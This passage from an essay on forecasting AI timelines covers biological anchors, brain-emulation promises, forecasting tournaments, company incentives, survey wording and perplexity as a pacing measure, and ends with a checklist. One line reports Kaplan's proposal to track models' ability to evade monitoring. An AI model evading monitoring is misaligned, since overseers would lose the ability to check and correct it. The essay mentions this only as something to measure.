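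| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all the brains in our evolutionary past | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. Her median estimate was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to around 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI could be transformative by automating research, which might need less training on long tasks.

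The anchors are far apart. A brain running at $10^{15}$ operations a second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs $10^{24}$ operations. Cotra's figure for evolution was around $10^{41}$. If the price of computing and the amount needed each halve every two and a half years, a factor of ten takes about four years, and the 17 factors of ten between these two anchors take about 70. As with the levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap, not knowing which anchor applies matters much more than the trend in computing.

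Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works". He argued that evolution and engineers use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The amount an AI project needs also depends on what the researchers know, and a good enough idea can cut it by a large and unpredictable factor. He expected AI sooner than Cotra's median.

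Armstrong and Sotala proposed a test that supports part of his case. They suggest imagining that history had differed in some way the model ignores, and asking whether its forecast would still make sense. If evolution had built our brains wastefully, with 100 times as many neurons for the same abilities, Moravec's method would predict AI about ten years later, assuming that computing power doubles every 18 months. But engineers would be working on the same problem with the same machines.

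Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the report as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If even a very wasteful method would be affordable by a certain year, AI is unlikely to take much longer. Bounding the date is a more modest and better use of the anchors than predicting a single year, which is what most readers wanted from them and what they were least useful for. The bound still assumes that somebody will know how to turn the computing into intelligence, but the scaling record since 2020 makes that assumption look much safer than it did in Moravec's day.

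### Byrnes's case that emulation needs understanding

In a 2023 LessWrong post about "uploading without reverse engineering", the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that copying a brain without understanding it, as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to do, probably won't work.

Neurons have many peculiarities. Some change slowly over hours, some respond to chemicals that drift in from elsewhere, and some may store information inside the cell rather than at its synapses. A few of these peculiarities are essential to what a circuit does, and others are incidental. Researchers who know what the circuit is for can tell which ones to measure. Without that knowledge, they have to copy all of them accurately in every type of cell, and they will have little idea where to look for the fault if the finished simulation doesn't work.

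Blue Brain's late discovery about how inhibitory neurons connect supports his view. The fly model of Minnick and colleagues is evidence against it, because the model steered towards odours even though its neurons were very simple. But nobody could have known beforehand which behaviours such simple neurons would reproduce.

The strongest reply to Byrnes is that machine learning might substitute for understanding by learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, as Schons hopes. Part of the problem would then require laborious work instead of new insight, but only after somebody shows that the prediction works.

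Byrnes also thinks that researchers who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build a brain-like AI first, without copying a particular person's brain. If he is right, emulation is unlikely to produce the first human-level AI, even if its supporters are right about scanning.

### Questions to ask before the date arrives

A detailed plan by respected experts is not enough to show that a goal can be reached by steady work without new insights. Armstrong and colleagues studied the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the founders of AI hoped to make major advances in one summer. They concluded that the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, although it was wildly wrong.

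The questions below are more useful for judging a forecast than the reputation of the experts who made it. The table shows the answers for Markram's promise of a talking brain and for the Riemann hypothesis, using only what people could have known beforehand.

| Question | Markram's brain, July 2009 | Riemann hypothesis, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the method already achieved smaller versions of the same goal? | No. A column ran, but nobody knew what it should be able to do | Yes. AI had solved hundreds of open problems |
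| Can the builders cheaply measure whether they are getting closer? | No | Partly. Lean can check each finished step, but not how far away the proof is |
| Will any working solution do? | No. He wanted to reproduce a brain from measurements | Yes. Any valid proof counts |
| Can money buy every missing piece at a known price? | No. Nobody could measure the wiring or the weights | No. Nobody knew which ideas were missing |
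| Does a measured trend lead to the goal itself? | No. The trend was in computing power | No |

Markram's promise fails on every row of the table. A forecaster in 2009 could have concluded that the ten-year timeline was a guess and that faster computers wouldn't be enough to meet it.

The answers for the Riemann hypothesis are mixed. The last two are reasons not to trust any particular year, including 2035 or 2050. The first and third are reasons to take the possibility of an early proof seriously, because a general method was already working on similar problems and needed to succeed only once. A sensible forecast would have spread its probability over several decades while giving the next year far more than the problem's age suggested.

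These cases are an easy test, since anyone choosing them now knows how they turned out. Getting the second one right would also have improved a forecaster's score only slightly. Someone who gave the proof a 5% chance of arriving in those 40 days, 100 times Claude's estimate, would have improved their Brier score from 0.999 to 0.90.

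## What carries over to forecasts of AI milestones

Someone whose only lesson from the brain projects was to expect delays would have done badly at forecasting AI since 2022. AI has its own record of dated forecasts going back to 1950, some much too early and others much too late. That record is the best test of whether the brain projects' lessons about comparison cases, incentives and definitions apply to AI.

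### Dates for human-level AI since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range. Of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that a date in that range is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too distant for anyone to prove the predictor wrong within a career.

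Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, but that conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the "expert" column recorded how people had arrived at their dates. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, admitted the error and noted that Grace had spotted it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

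Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, though the groups are small. We don't yet know how accurate their predictions were, because a prediction made in 2010 for 10 to 25 years ahead could still come true by 2035.

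Some of the earliest predictions clearly failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, wrote that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed many of the original predictions and found a mixed record, although sceptics often conclude from such cases that AI researchers always promise too much. The hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. In a 1973 survey, almost all the participants correctly expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years.

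He also found that about 70% of the individual predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The database therefore holds far fewer than 95 independent opinions. The brain promises have the same problem, since four of the five came from Markram.

### Test scores came early and driverless cars came late

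More recent forecasts have often erred the other way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI later achieved.

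| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than giving every question a 50% probability. But the four questions are closely related, so a single surprise about AI accounts for much of the error.

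The same tournament shows that forecasters don't underestimate progress in every technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured a sixtieth of what the experts had forecast.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

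In 2026 AI again moved faster than forecasters expected. The evaluation group METR measures an AI's "80% time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the institute began a new survey on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the time horizon had risen by 1.6 of the expected 1.9 hours in 18 days. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, about nine years before Metaculus's central estimate.

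Driverless cars have arrived later than predicted. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in 2020, in part of Phoenix. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

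A self-driving car has to meet a much higher standard than a model taking a test. An AI that solves 90% of the problems in MATH has nearly finished the benchmark, but a car that handles only 90% of junctions is far too dangerous to use. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so a company has to test its cars over an enormous distance to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

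### The dispute over reference classes

Forecasters who take the outside view still disagree about which of these records to use. A sceptic can point to Simon, Brin and Musk and expect delay, while an optimist can point to the Olympiad and the Riemann proof.

Some people choose a much wider reference class. The economist Robin Hanson treated farming and industry as earlier jumps in the world's growth and argued that another is due. Armstrong and Sotala objected that his model makes the date of the industrial revolution close to inevitable and so contradicts many plausible histories of how it began.

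Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson, has argued that the outside view works only when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as a student's next essay does. In his view, an unprecedented machine has no reference class. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in a 2021 LessWrong post that people used "outside view" for everything from base rates to trend lines to trusting experts, and suggested they name the method they were using.

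Yudkowsky has a point, because the brain promises and the Olympiad have little in common beyond being ambitious. But a forecaster who discards every class is left with the details of the plan, and those details convinced both Markram and Dalrymple. A better answer is to choose cases by what someone must do to reach the milestone, rather than by whether it involves AI:

| Kind of milestone | Cases | Usual error |
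|---|---|---|
| A score or medal on a fixed test | MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad | Too late |
| A proof that a computer can check | Riemann hypothesis | Too late |
| A product that must be safe in public | Driverless cars | Too early |
| Human-level AI | Predictions since 1950 | Too early among those already due |

These are only a few cases, and it is easy to sort them neatly now that the results are in.

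An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a company promises a household robot that can do any chore by 2032. The promise resembles the bold brain promises, whose base rate is about 14%. It also resembles measured AI milestones, since the company can train the robot on millions of attempts and count its failures. Assume that 70% of such milestones arrive on time. If a forecaster gives the brain class a weight $w$, the estimate is

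$$p = 0.14\,w + 0.70\,(1-w)$$

| Weight on the brain promises | Chance that the robot arrives on time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 75% | 28% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 0% | 70% |

Collecting more cases would help much less than choosing the right weight. A sixth missed brain promise would lower that base rate from 1 in 7 to 1 in 8, less than two percentage points, while moving a quarter of the weight changes the answer by 14 points.

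Evidence about the robot itself doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Suppose the company shows a demonstration that is three times as likely if the robot will be on time as if it won't. That raises a 14% forecast to 33% and a 70% forecast to 88%. Two people who agree about the demonstration would still be 55 points apart, compared with 56 before.

### Company dates and outside panels

AI companies have a reason to announce early dates because they need to attract investors and staff. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities including matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Neither statement included a probability.

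Outside panels give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

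Many readers will remember only "2050", which leaves out the "if". Multiplying the medians gives a rough unconditional chance:

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\% \text{ by } 2050$$

The chance does not reach 50% until about 2057, assuming it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's series of mathematical proofs, so some members might give earlier dates now.

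In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff and 5% of US workers think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

The staff may be exaggerating, or they may know more. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults say it lets them do some task in a quarter of the time or less, so the staff have seen larger gains. But they also work for a company whose value depends on AI progress, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives the sample as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It also reports that the public's answers imply median US growth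 of 5.4% in 2030 in Anthropic's economic model, while the staff's imply 17.1%. Even the public's figure is about twice the normal rate, which is a reason to distrust the model, the answers, or both.

So far, the evidence suggests that people with a stake in AI have not been worse at forecasting it. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. But the climate experts missed by more than the superforecasters on both hydrogen and carbon capture. People close to a technology seem to lean towards predicting fast progress, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

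However, tournament experts had much less at stake than a chief executive, and executives' forecasts are hard to score. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, and that October he said this was true within Anthropic, though it was not true of the software industry as a whole.

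Incentives can also push dates later. After the failures of the 1960s, an AI researcher who predicted human-level AI soon risked looking foolish, while one who said "not for 50 years" could expect to be retired before the prediction was tested. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to say dangerous abilities are far off. Under their contract, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so Microsoft had a reason to prefer a late declaration and OpenAI an early one. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any such declaration.

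Adding several years to every company's date would therefore be a mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters, each with different weaknesses, and finds that all five shortened their estimates in recent years. It considers none of the groups especially reliable, but the shift is informative because some of the forecasters have little to gain from predicting an early date.

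### How wording moves the date

In autumn 2023, a team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The team asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when it would be possible to build machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2116.

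The date when machines can do every occupation should not be later than the date when they can do every task, because occupations are made up of tasks. Both questions were about when machines could do the work, not when employers would adopt them. The researchers probably pictured a list of tasks for the first question and the disappearance of all human jobs for the second. The 69-year gap between their answers to two such similar questions is much larger than most disagreements between optimists and sceptics.

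| Milestone | Who answered | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person | Top-cited AI scientists, in a survey published in 2014 | 2050 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
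| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Experts, 2026 | 2030 |

The 2014 and 2026 surveys both produced the date 2050, but for different milestones, so the shared date doesn't show that expectations stayed the same. The later panel forecast when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals rather than a typical worker, although the panel could ignore most physical work.

Even a careful definition can be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. This is much more precise than "human-level", but no company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to guess what the company would do.

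The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by asking whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, but a forecast of the panel's opinion is easy to confuse with a forecast of the world. If Ana is certain that 60% of the panel will call progress "rapid" in 2030, she has not given a 60% chance of rapid progress. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, describe an error in how the institute had framed an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised its report.

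Anthropic's "Nobel-level discovery" has a similar weakness. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so people could argue about whether the Riemann proof already qualifies.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a measure that avoids vague words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He wanted companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

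Log-perplexity is the loss $L$ that developers reduce in training, and perplexity is $e^L$. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's log-perplexities as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and the 0.76 model's to a choice among 2.1.

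OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. To turn that into a date, a forecaster has to choose a trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from then on. Getting from 0.76 to the new range would take

$$\frac{0.06 \text{ to } 0.08}{0.156} \approx 5 \text{ to } 6 \text{ months,} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.06 \text{ to } 0.08}{0.022} \approx 2.7 \text{ to } 3.6 \text{ years.}$$

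Which trend to use depends on why progress sped up. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the fast pace mostly reflects a backlog and shouldn't last. At the average rate since GPT-3.5, about 0.06 a year, the new range would be 12 to 17 months after the 0.76 model.

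Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them:

1. Loss misses what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
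2. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

The first drawback matters most for forecasting. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, so loss is a far better guide to ability than neuron counts were. But a forecaster who predicted o3's loss perfectly would still have missed most of its improvement over GPT-4o.

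Lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose that model A answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a 60% probability. Model B answers 90% correctly but always claims to be 99.9% sure. Their losses are

$$L_A = -0.8\ln 0.6 - 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.59, \qquad L_B = -0.9\ln 0.999 - 0.1\ln 0.001 \approx 0.69.$$

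Model B is right more often, but its loss is higher because its few mistakes are so confident.

Kaplan suggests also tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Outsiders would also need a way to check the measurement, because OpenAI tested its models on its own code and nobody else can repeat the test without that data.

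### A checklist for AI forecasts

1. Write the milestone so that a stranger could judge it, then try it on a near miss. Would the Riemann proof count as a Nobel-level discovery?
2. Decide whether reaching it means passing a test, selling a safe product or matching people in general, and look for past forecasts of the same kind.
3. Calculate the base rate from at least two reasonable reference classes. If the answers are far apart, report both.
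4. Extend the measured trend, and ask for a specific reason before departing from it.
5. Ask what the forecaster gains from an early date and from a late one, and compare the forecast with one from somebody who gains neither way.
6. Separate the conditions, such as funding or "if it happens before 2100", and give each its own probability.
7. Give probabilities for several dates, and score each one when it arrives.
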